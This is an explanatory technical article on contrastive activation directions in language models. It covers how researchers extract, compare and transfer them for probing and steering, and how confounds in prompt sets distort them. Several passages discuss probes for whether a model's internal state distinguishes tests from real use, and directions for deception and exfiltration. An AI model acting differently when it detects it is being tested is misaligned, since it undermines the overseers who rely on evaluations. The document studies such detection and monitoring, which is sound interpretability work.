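# Contrastive Activation Directions Across Language Models: Finding, Orthogonalising and Transferring Them

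## What is a contrastive activation direction, and what does it mean to find one across models?

A contrastive activation direction is the direction in which a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, shift on average between texts that show some concept and matching texts that do not. To find one, researchers run both sets of texts through the model, record its activations, and subtract one set's average from the other's. They have done this for sentiment, truthfulness and character traits, and for subtler matters such as whether a model's internal state differs between a test and ordinary use. They can use the direction to detect the concept in new text, or to push the model's output towards or away from it. Each direction comes from one particular model, which leaves open whether the finding holds in other models, and in what sense.

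### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion trained parameters. Each layer computes an output from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens and adds it to the current token's vector. The residual stream is the running total, the token's starting vector plus the outputs of every layer so far (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

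An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. The list has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in early experiments, and usually several thousand in current open models. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Each token has its own point at each layer, so a researcher has to choose which to record. Sadeghi and Becker use the last token of a text, when the model has processed all of it.

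### From two averages to one direction

Suppose a model's activations had only two entries, so that each could be plotted as a point. Three positive restaurant reviews have activations (4, 5), (6, 5) and (5, 8), and three negative ones have (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The positive reviews average (5, 6) and the negative ones (2, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the mean difference, (3, 4), which is an arrow from the negative average to the positive one. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which is the contrastive activation direction.

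The subtraction works because the two sets have much in common, and whatever they share on average cancels out. Here, all six texts are in English, are about restaurants and are a few sentences long. Any average difference between the sets remains, whether or not the researcher intended it. If the happy customers also wrote longer reviews, the direction partly reflects length as well as sentiment. The mean difference also ignores how widely the activations in each set are spread, which is why several competing formulas exist.

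### Reading and steering

Researchers use a direction in two ways. The first is as a probe, which reads a concept from a new activation. They take the dot product of the direction and the activation by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The positive review at (5, 8) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4, and the negative one at (2, 1) scores 2.0.

The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect ranking. Suppose we add a fourth positive review at (3, 2). It scores 3.4, below the negative review at (3, 3), which scores 4.2. Four positive and three negative reviews make twelve pairs, and eleven are in the right order, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A proper test would score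 only reviews that were not used to build the direction.

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs. Adding five times (0.6, 0.8) to the negative review at (2, 1) moves it to (5, 5), among the positive reviews, and the later layers compute from the new activations. Researchers can use the same vector to measure a trait and to steer the model. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), researchers projected a model's activations at layer 20 onto a trait direction to measure the trait, then added the same vector with a positive or negative multiplier and recorded choices such as how much money the model shared in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how to split a sum.

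A direction's success at detecting a concept is weak evidence that it can steer the model's behaviour, and vice versa. A probe can do well by detecting a feature that merely correlates with the concept, and changing that feature may not change behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker compared detection and steering for truthfulness in three models. When the directions disturbed unrelated text equally, the one that detected truthfulness best shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as far as the mean difference did. Some mean differences also fail to steer. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) computed them for 67 behaviours, such as concision and thoroughness, in each of three models. Only 52, 52 and 47 of them reliably shifted the behaviour they came from.

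Cosine measures how closely two directions align. For unit vectors it is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they are opposite. In the sketch, (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.96 with (0.8, 0.6) and of 0 with (−0.8, 0.6). In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 between two extracted directions already indicates a good deal of overlap.

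The word "pair" causes some confusion because it is used for both prompts and directions. A contrastive pair is two prompts meant to differ only in the concept under study, and "paired" describes those prompts. Researchers also often handle two directions as a pair, such as one for a trait and one for a writing style that tends to come with it. They orthogonalise the first against the second, changing it until the cosine between the two is zero.

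### A short history

Researchers were adding and subtracting word vectors by 2013, and by 2016 they could make generated faces smile by adding a "smile" vector. Current work on language models began in August 2023 with activation addition. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the result during generation. The model then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector from a single pair is noisy, and two groups soon used many more pairs. In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed a general method for reading and controlling concepts in *Representation Engineering*. Their direction was a principal component of the paired differences, the axis along which the differences vary most.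 That December, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. Each pair was one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters appended, so the prompts differed by a single token. The mean difference has since become the standard starting point.

### Two prompt sets, or two checkpoints

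So far the contrast has been between prompts given to the same model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), for example, maps 240 character traits, such as "speculative" and "acerbic". For each trait, a strong model wrote system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that encouraged or discouraged it. The trait's vector is the mean activation over responses to the encouraging prompts minus the mean over responses to the discouraging ones.

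Researchers can also find a contrastive direction by keeping the prompts fixed and changing the model. They feed the same texts to two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, and subtract one set of activations from the other. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies this to models with extra training on a narrow subject. The experimenters ran 10,000 random texts through each model before and after that training and averaged the differences over the first five tokens. The differences reflected the training subject even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the experimenters added the difference for a model trained on false facts about cake baking, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced something like a cake recipe. They suspect that overfitting causes these traces.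 Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect, so broader training may well leave fainter traces.

Contrasting two prompt sets shows how one model's activations differ between two situations, while contrasting two checkpoints shows what training changed, even if no one has a name for the change. The two methods can still produce similar directions. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied how models give in to misleading hints such as "I think the answer is B." They built one vector by subtracting the original Llama-3.1-8B's activations from those of a version trained on assistant dialogues, using prompts with no hint. They built the other from the original model alone, subtracting its activations on a prompt from its activations when eight ordinary dialogue turns came before that prompt. The two vectors had cosine similarities of 0.64 and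 0.72 at the two layers the paper reports.

With no vector added, the original model gave the hinted wrong answer on 18% of 120 test prompts. Adding the checkpoint vector raised that to 87–88%, and adding the dialogue vector raised it to 53–62%. A random vector of about the same size did not change it. Some of the test prompts repeated questions used to build the vectors, which may have inflated these rates. A third vector, built from the same two checkpoints but on general prompts instead of multiple-choice questions, raised the rate only to 28%, even though it was about as close to the checkpoint vector as the dialogue vector was, with cosines of 0.70 and 0.68. A high cosine is therefore evidence that two vectors share content, but they may still affect the model differently.

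### Lineages and families

Developers first pretrain a base model on a large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions, hold conversations or reason at length. A lineage is a base model together with all the models trained further from it. For example, Meta tuned Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the Allen Institute for AI separately tuned the same base into Tulu-3, so both models belong to the same lineage. Models in a lineage can still behave differently. Gupta and colleagues found that misleading hints swayed Meta's model clearly less than the final Tulu-3 model.

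A family is a developer's series of models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. A family usually contains several lineages, because each size has its own base model. Qwen 2.5, for instance, comes in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Further training starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only modestly, so the 700th entry of an activation plays much the same role before and after. In two separately pretrained models, the 700th entries have nothing to do with each other, and the activations may not even have the same number of entries. Their scales can differ too. Sadeghi and Becker found that, among texts of the same class, the average variance of an activation entry was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. A cosine taken directly between a Llama direction and a Gemma direction is therefore meaningless,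 even if it can be computed.

### Rerun, reuse and mapped transfer

Researchers who write that a direction "transfers" or is "universal" may mean any of three things.

Rerunning the method on another model reuses the prompts but extracts a new direction. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same 203 pairs of prompts, one of each pair describing a test and the other real use, to extract a direction in each of 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families. At each model's best layer, the AUROC on a separate benchmark ranged from 0.59 to 0.87. A rerun needs this kind of evidence, a score on new texts in every model. Good scores would show that the method works and that each model encodes something that distinguishes the two sets, but not that it is the same thing in every model. One model's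 direction might follow the concept, and another's a habit of wording in the prompts.

Reuse means adding one model's vector, unchanged, to the activations of a related model with the same activation space. Panickssery and colleagues did this early on with vectors from the Llama 2 base model, which also steered its chat-tuned descendant, most clearly between layers 10 and 15. Evidence for reuse has to come from the vector's effect on the receiving model, compared with the effect of a vector extracted from that model itself. A matched control, such as a random direction at the same strength, is also needed because a large enough vector in any direction changes what a model writes. Cosine similarity is meaningful within a shared activation space, but the hint experiments are a reason not to rely on it alone.

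Mapped transfer translates a direction into a different activation space. Sadeghi and Becker ran 12,800 neutral texts through two models and fitted a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, instead describe a direction by its cosines with a model's activations on 300 fixed "anchor" prompts. They can then compare the resulting 300 numbers between families. Models within one family can also need a map. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with vectors translated from 1- and 3-billion-parameter models in the same family, whose activations have fewer dimensions.

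This claim needs the most evidence because the map can introduce errors of its own. If researchers fit the map on texts labelled for the concept, the map itself may supply the concept, which is a reason to fit it on neutral text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which carries vectors for single words between models, uses a fuller set of comparisons that includes the target model's own vector, a random direction, and a map fitted on deliberately mismatched words. If the mismatched map does as well as the real one, the supposed correspondence between the two models contributes nothing. A failed or partial transfer is harder to interpret. Between model families, Sadeghi and Becker's translated mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own, and they allow that part of the loss may come from the maps rather than from any disagreement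 between the models.

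## Where do the prompt sets come from, and what else can they pick up?

Rerunning the extraction, reusing a direction and mapping it to another model all start from a set of prompts, so a flaw in the set affects every model where the direction is used. The mean difference includes unintended contrasts along with the intended one, so most of the work in building a set is matching the two sides on everything except the concept.

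### A direction for doubt that also measures length

Suppose we want a direction for expressed doubt and write fifty pairs about travel. A typical positive text is "It is not yet possible to establish with confidence whether the ferry will depart on schedule", and its partner is "The ferry leaves at nine". The positive text expresses doubt, but it is also three times as long and much more formal. Most of the other positive texts are also longer and more formal than their partners.

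Suppose a model's activations have just three entries, which rise with doubt, length and formality respectively. Real activations are more complicated, but the arithmetic is the same. If the mean difference is (2, 2, 1), its norm is 3, so the direction is about (0.67, 0.67, 0.33). A casual message, "no idea if the ferry's running", has the activation (2, 0, 0) and scores 1.3 on the probe. A long official notice confirming the departure has (0, 3, 2) and scores 2.7, twice as high, although it expresses no doubt.

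The probe would probably rank more pairs of the same kind perfectly, because length and formality separate those pairs as well as doubt does, so testing it on them would not expose the fault. Averaging over five hundred pairs would not help either, because the average would only converge on (2, 2, 1).

Rewriting the negative texts helps. If the partner becomes "It is now possible to confirm with confidence that the ferry will depart on schedule", length and formality match, the mean difference is (2, 0, 0), and the message scores 2 and the notice scores 0. We could also leave the individual pairs mismatched and make the mismatches cancel, by making the doubtful text the long, formal one in half the pairs and the short, casual one in the other half. A researcher who knows about a confound can try to subtract it from the direction afterwards, but balancing the set is usually simpler.

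### From a concept to a set of pairs

The builder of a prompt set has to choose the type of negative text early. Pairing doubtful texts with confident ones gives an axis from certainty to doubt, with texts that take no position somewhere in the middle. Pairing doubtful texts with neutral ones gives an axis for the presence of doubt. Both are legitimate, but they are different directions, and papers often use the same name for either.

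Writing the pairs by hand or from templates gives the most control, but it is still easy to vary more than the intended trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) includes sample pairs for its traits. For formality, the positive prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance, and the negative one asks the model to text a friend about how the quarter went. The medium and the reader change along with the formality, and very likely the length of the reply does too. For truthfulness, one prompt asks for an accurate summary of an event and the other for invented details, so the contrast is partly between reporting and making things up.

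Researchers can cover hundreds of concepts by having a language model write the prompts. For each trait, *The Assistant Axis* used five pairs of system prompts and generated 2,400 responses on each side. The choice of prompt-writing model may matter less than one would expect. *PERSONA* (2026) tested this by swapping the model that wrote the contrasting system prompts, extracting personality vectors from Llama-3-8B each time, and scoring the steered model on a personality benchmark. Compact open models did well, although the main experiments had used a much larger commercial one to write the prompts. The vectors could still carry habits that all these prompt-writing models share.

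A third source is existing labelled data. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes the usual method for question-answering benchmarks, in which the positive sample is a question followed by its correct answer. For a dataset of rated responses, the paper pairs each prompt with a response that people preferred and with a low-quality one. Using the same prompt on both sides removes a lot of unwanted variation, but a preferred response can also be longer or better organised, and those differences remain in the contrast. Some benchmark sets are worse because their positive and negative halves come from different sources.

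Texts can also be matched after they are collected. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) records the activation of every token in a positive and a negative dataset, then subtracts from each positive activation the most similar negative activation in the same batch, by cosine. Several positive activations may share one negative partner. Similar activations probably come from similar words in similar contexts, so the subtraction should cancel the effects of both. Matching can only cancel variation that both datasets contain. It can't cancel formality, for example, if every positive text is formal and no negative text is.

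### Template and token position

After choosing the pairs, the researcher has to choose the text around them and the token at which to record activations. Ong and colleagues used about 50 pairs for each behaviour. Each pair uses the same prompt in the same template, with the behaviour expressed in one version and suppressed in the other. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to answer. *The Assistant Axis* instead averages activations over every token of the response. That average includes a good deal of information about how the model writes when it displays the trait, which the researcher may not want.

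Prompt format can change a steering vector substantially, even when the questions stay the same. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat, presenting the same questions in seven formats. Each format used one or more of three options: appending the answer to the question, putting an instruction before the question, and including five worked examples. At least one option was needed to make the positive and negative prompts differ. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet every format moved the model's answers the intended way on average, and none was clearly the best.

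Two groups could study the same trait with the same questions but different prompt templates, and end up with nearly orthogonal vectors that steer about equally well. The low cosine similarity between the vectors would then reflect the templates, not a disagreement about the trait. This complicates comparisons between models, and is a reason to keep the template as strictly fixed as the concept when rerunning a method.

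### How many pairs

Published prompt sets range from 16 pairs, used in one probe for whether a model's activations distinguish a test from real use, to about 250 pairs per concept. Sampling noise limits how small a set can be. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) computed a reference vector from 500 pairs for each of 36 behaviours. Braun then compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets at each size. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity with the reference passed 0.9 by 100 pairs and 0.95 by 150.

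Those figures overstate the agreement a little, because each subset is part of the reference. Even if the differences were pure noise, 150 pairs out of 500 would give an expected cosine of about √(150/500), or 0.55. But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 samples varied so much that the variation obscured the differences between formats, whereas vectors from repeated draws of 200 to 500 samples agreed, with cosines above 0.99.

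The number of pairs needed also depends on the model. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, split each concept's 250 pairs into halves and computed a direction from each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 in seven models from six families, but only 0.76 in Gemma-2-2b with the same pairs. A set large enough for one family can be too small for another, and a researcher who skips this check could mistake the extra noise for a real difference between the families.

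Using more contrastive pairs also seems to help steering more than choosing pairs that differ more sharply. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the number of contrastive examples for each behaviour. As the set grew, the raw difference between the two average activations shrank, but steering improved. The paper recommends collecting more examples over looking for maximally different ones.

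A vector can be stable without being valid. Stability means that another draw from the same set would reproduce the vector, and the doubt direction above would be perfectly stable. Stability does not guarantee reliable steering either. With 250 training samples per vector, Braun and colleagues still found that steering moved about a third of their test questions the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

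### Holding out a test set and screening the prompts

A held-out test is more useful the more its texts differ from those used to build the probe. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) kept its extraction and evaluation prompts entirely separate. The non-identifiability study went further, using 50 held-out prompts, some of which change the topic or genre. A test with short formal texts and long casual ones would have revealed the ferry problem.

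Researchers screen pairs to remove bad ones before averaging. When a model generates the responses, they usually score each one from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. The pipeline in *Neural Transparency* (2025) keeps a response to an encouraging prompt if it scores above 50 and a response to a discouraging prompt if it scores below 50, so responses scoring 51 and 49 both pass although they hardly differ. *The Assistant Axis* required a gap of at least 50 points between the two sides. This is stricter, but it still checks only how strongly each side shows the trait, so a pair could pass even if one response were twice as long as the other.

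Ong and colleagues apply a stricter screen to the prompts on which they test steering, but not to the 50 pairs that produce each direction. They drafted these test prompts to give a behaviour an occasion to appear without naming it. For example, "Book me a flight" gives the model a reason to ask a clarifying question but does not ask for one. A candidate set then has to pass two checks.

The construct check tests whether steering a behaviour changes a separate judge model's score for that behaviour on these prompts. The discriminant check requires this change to be at least 1.5 times the largest change in any other behaviour's score. For example, if steering towards concision raised the concision score by 0.9 and the largest change in any other score was 0.5, the ratio would be 1.8 and the prompt set would pass. If the largest other change were 0.7, the ratio would be about 1.3 and the set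 would fail.

The discriminant check is the more interesting of the two because it tests for unintended content. But a set of prompts can fail it either because the prompts elicit several behaviours at once or because the direction itself is a mixture. And because the screen selects test prompts that elicit behaviours separately, it could make directions look somewhat less mixed than they would on arbitrary text. Ong and colleagues say they never consulted the final side-effect results when choosing prompts, which rules out the most obvious kind of tuning.

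Even so, a single pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects across the three models. Adjusting for response length did not remove it. It is hard to tell from these data whether the pattern comes from the pairs or from how the models organise behaviour. I would guess both, because it is hard to write fifty prompts that suppress "thoroughness" without also asking for less text.

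### A corpus that language models wrote

Henry's corpus contains errors despite careful filtering. It has 250 pairs of passages for each of 17 concepts, from sentiment and formality to deception and exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data). Fourteen models from five developers wrote the passages, which are about 150–350 tokens long. The two passages in a pair share a topic and a register, and Henry kept a pair only if every model that contributed to it agreed on the label.

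The exfiltration labels were nevertheless reversed in about 72% of the pairs. If every pair differed by the same vector d, the mean difference would be 0.28d − 0.72d = −0.44d, which points backwards and has less than half the correct length. Scaling the direction to unit length hides the shrinkage. Henry also compares directions by absolute cosine, which is the same whether or not a direction is reversed. Henry corrected the labels, extracted the direction again from 249 pairs, and reports only the new results.

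A human check then found a subtler fault. Thirty-one people rated a sample of 180 pairs and found 119 of them (66%) clean. Fourteen of the concepts did well, but none of the ten sampled pairs for moral valence was clean, and causation and deception were also weak. For these three concepts, the negative texts tended to express the opposite pole instead of leaving the concept out. A morally bad passage has as much moral content as a good one, so the moral valence direction runs from bad to good and does not track whether a text has moral content.

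*The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), which uses the same corpus, notes that such pairs still produce a stable direction that causally affects the model. No automated measure of separation can catch the mistake, because a probe separates opposites perfectly. Leaving out the three concepts did not change Henry's main result, a comparison between layers, but any claim specifically about "moral valence" would be about the wrong contrast.

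Henry also admits that all fourteen generators are language models. A companion study found that removing any one of them leaves the results intact, but they could still share a stock way of sounding sarcastic or urgent, and a direction could follow that style instead of the concept. Henry proposes repeating the extraction with human-written pairs and a control matched for register, which would settle the question, but has not done so. This matters most for comparisons between model families, because if Llama and Qwen models both separate the passages, they may both be responding to the same machine-made style.

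### What the surface of a prompt already predicts

When researchers cannot match their prompt sets in every respect, they can measure how well a probe could predict from the remaining differences alone. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied prompts in which the system prompt and the user give incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON, a structured data format, and to answer in plain English. They wrote 41 such conflicts, phrased each side in five styles, from plain to insistent, and used simple programs to check which instruction the model followed. They then trained probes to predict this from the activation at the last token before the answer.

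On Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, so guessing gives 0.5. But some instructions win far more often than others. Without using activations, a classifier given only the conflict, the two styles and which instruction was in the system prompt reached 0.80. The probe's real margin is therefore the 17 points above that classifier, rather than the 47 above guessing. Shuffling the labels, a common control, gave about 0.5 and would not have revealed this.

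The same check on two other models gave similar margins:

| Model | Best probe | Surface baseline | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 17 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.75 | 20 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.93 | 0.77 | 16 points |

Even the probe's margin over the baseline may overstate what the activations add. The baseline weighs each surface feature separately, so it may miss combinations, such as an instruction that the model follows only when the user pleads for it. An activation probe could detect these combinations without detecting anything like a decision between the two sides.

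The transfer tests give more cause for caution. On Qwen and gpt-oss, probes trained at the last token of the system prompt and tested at other positions, or the reverse, scored at chance (0.47–0.53). Probes did well only at the position where they were trained, including the end of the system prompt, where the model has not yet read the user's instruction. A probe there can only use the system prompt to predict the winner, and the system prompt is already much of the surface baseline's input.

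Probes also transferred poorly between kinds of instruction. Those trained on one category and tested on another averaged 0.50 on Qwen and 0.56 on gpt-oss, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 when trained and tested on the same category. The within-category scores are far below the pooled ones. Smaller training sets may explain part of that gap, but we would also expect it if the pooled probe gained a lot from telling the categories apart.

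### When the contrast is really the answer

An unwanted difference can also enter through the model's own output. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to judge whether a statement follows from a premise or contradicts it. The model almost always answered "entailment", so it got nearly every entailment case right and every contradiction wrong. Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector by subtracting the mean activation on failures from the mean on successes. Adding this vector raised accuracy on the failed problems to 100%.

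In this setting, getting a contradiction right means little more than producing the word "contradiction", so the contrast between success and failure is confounded with the contrast between two answers. The vector may therefore appear to repair the model's reasoning when it is only making one answer more likely. When Yuan and Vlachos added the same vector on problems the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called true entailments contradictions. Using a principal component instead of the mean difference did no better.

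They suggest balancing successes and failures within each class, or swapping the answer labels in the templates so that neither word is associated with success. They also test whether the vector leaves cases that were already right unchanged, which a vector that merely favours one answer will not do. This test is easy to run and would suit many other traits.

### The persona in the background

Matching relies on the assumption that whatever the two prompt sets share adds the same amount to both, and so cancels in the subtraction. If a shared feature instead changes how the model represents the concept, the difference also changes, and matching cannot reveal this from within the set.

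A trait vector also appears to pick up the persona the model is playing when the vector is extracted. Researchers usually extract these vectors while the model plays its default role as a helpful assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the same trait, such as assertiveness, gives a materially different vector when a prompt has the model play someone else. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and were associated with differences in steering and in how well probes worked. A probe for misbehaviour built on the default assistant could therefore work less well when the model adopts another persona.

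*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It trained a direction for the model's preferences between tasks on the default assistant alone, then used it to steer the model under six personas. Steering one task up and the other down moved the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 0.05 to about 0.95 on average, and every persona responded strongly. Steering only one of the tasks had roughly half the effect.

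These results are compatible, since the vectors for different personas can differ and still share enough to steer all the personas. It is less clear what the shared part represents. On open-ended prompts, the same preference direction appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian, and the experimenters consider the possibility that it tracks compliance with the persona prompt. Including several personas on both sides of a prompt set would help distinguish preference from compliance, but would require a larger set.

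## Which calculation turns paired activations into a direction?

After running the prompts, a researcher has two sets of activations, one positive and one negative, and needs a single vector from them. Four calculations are common, and they can give quite different vectors from the same data. This is partly why a vector that detects a concept well may not steer it well.

### The average difference and the main axis of difference

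The mean difference is Δ = μ₊ − μ₋. As *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) points out, it doesn't require pairs, because the two averages can come from unmatched sets of different sizes. For paired activations, Δ also equals the average of the pair differences, d = a₊ − a₋.

Principal component analysis (PCA) does need pairs. It finds the unit vector u that maximises the sum of (u · d)² over all pairs, where d is the difference within a pair. Suppose three pairs have the differences (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 0). The squares sum to 48 along the first entry and 2 along the second, so the first principal component is (1, 0), the same direction as the mean difference. Now suppose the differences are (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, 0). The mean difference still points along (1, 0), but the sums are 3 and 18, so the first principal component is (0, 1), at right angles to it. The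 second entry might track length, with the positive text much longer in one pair and much shorter in another. These length differences cancel in the mean, but PCA squares them, so the principal component follows length instead.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, describe a trade-off between PCA and the mean difference. PCA keeps only the dominant axis, so it loses the concept when something else, such as formatting, varies more. The mean difference keeps everything that differs systematically between the two sets, so it mixes the concept with any other systematic differences.

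Standard PCA software can also give the wrong direction, because it first centres the data by subtracting the average. For paired differences, that average is the mean difference itself, so centring removes it and leaves the axis on which the pairs disagree. Centring the first three differences above gives (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), and the principal component changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

Published methods differ on whether to centre the paired differences before PCA. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the centred version. *VERB* (2021), a tool for studying bias in word vectors, leaves the differences uncentred. The steering library *EasySteer* (2025) has an option that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations, leaving d/2 and −d/2. These average to zero, so centring them changes nothing. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* multiplies each difference by a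 random +1 or −1, to much the same effect. Two papers that both report "PCA on paired differences" may therefore have computed different directions. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, since u and −u fit equally well, and *EasySteer* flips it if the negative examples score higher on average.

### Directions that allow for spread

The logistic-regression probe is a classifier that learns a vector w and an offset b so that w · a + b, mapped to the range 0 to 1, is near 1 for positive activations and near 0 for negative ones. The probe's direction is w scaled to unit length.

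The Fisher discriminant serves much the same purpose with a formula, w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ. Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much each entry varies among texts of the same class and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less relative weight to entries that vary more within a class.

Suppose the mean difference Δ is (1, 1), the within-class variances are 4 in the first entry and 0.25 in the second, and the entries are uncorrelated. If each class is normally distributed, the AUROC depends only on the gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. For Δ itself, the gap is 2 and the standard deviation is √4.25, or 2.06, so the ratio is 0.97 and the AUROC is about 0.75. The discriminant divides each entry of Δ by its variance, giving (0.25, 4). The standard deviation is still 2.06, but the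 gap is 4.25, so the ratio rises to 2.06 and the AUROC to about 0.93. The cosine between the two vectors is about 0.75.

The discriminant lies almost entirely along the second entry, because the first is too noisy to help much in separating the classes. This is a drawback for steering, because the classes differ equally in both entries but steering along the discriminant barely changes the first.

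The difference between reading and steering is even clearer when noise is correlated. Suppose the classes differ only in the first entry, so Δ = (1, 0), but both entries have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.9). The second entry contains nothing about the concept, but subtracting it cancels noise in the first, which raises the detection AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95. Steering with the same vector would also push down the unrelated second entry.

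Sadeghi and Becker connect the two ends with a family of directions controlled by a single number, λ:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ swamps Σ and leaves the mean difference. A small λ leaves the covariance adjustment nearly intact, and as λ approaches zero the result approaches the Fisher discriminant, provided Σ has an inverse. They measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry, because activation scales differ so much between models. In the first example τ is (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125, and λ = τ gives a direction between the two ends:

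| Direction | Unit vector | AUROC | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.75 | 1 |
| λ = τ | (0.36, 0.93) | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Fisher discriminant | (0.06, 1.00) | 0.93 | 0.75 |

In practice Σ usually has no inverse, because there are fewer examples than activation entries. Sadeghi and Becker estimated it from 2,944 labelled answers for truthfulness and 1,000 reviews for sentiment, while Llama's activations have 4,096 entries. As λ shrinks, the direction then approaches the part of the mean difference that lies outside the variation in the training texts, not the Fisher discriminant. Logistic regression has a related problem, because with more entries than examples, many directions separate the training texts perfectly. The penalty on large weights then determines which one the fit returns.

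If the classes were Gaussian with equal covariances and data were unlimited, logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant would give the same direction, and no other score would detect the concept better. On real data, *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) found cosines of 0.80 to 0.84 between the two directions. The paper's PCA directions had cosines below 0.01 with both.

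### The best probe and the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker tested 13 values of λ and the mean difference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used true and false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, for truthfulness. They used Yelp reviews for sentiment. They read and steered each model at one layer, a little before the middle.

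A direction could seem to steer better only because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, they measured how far each push changed the model's next-word probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, and compared all directions at strengths that produced the same small change. They measured the effect on truthfulness as the change in how strongly the model favoured the true answer over the best false one, and the effect on sentiment as the change in the odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

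Detection was best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on new texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best at λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference.

For truthfulness, no direction on the path steered clearly better than the mean difference. The largest gain was 9.6%, in Qwen, just short of the 10% threshold set in advance. The sentiment results looked different at first. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction, chosen on one set of reviews and tested on another, steered 27–56% better.

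Most of that gain came from the texts. The sentiment probe had read the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompt was only the first 24 words plus the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's own effect:

| Concept and model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best intermediate, original texts | Best intermediate, matched texts |
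|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
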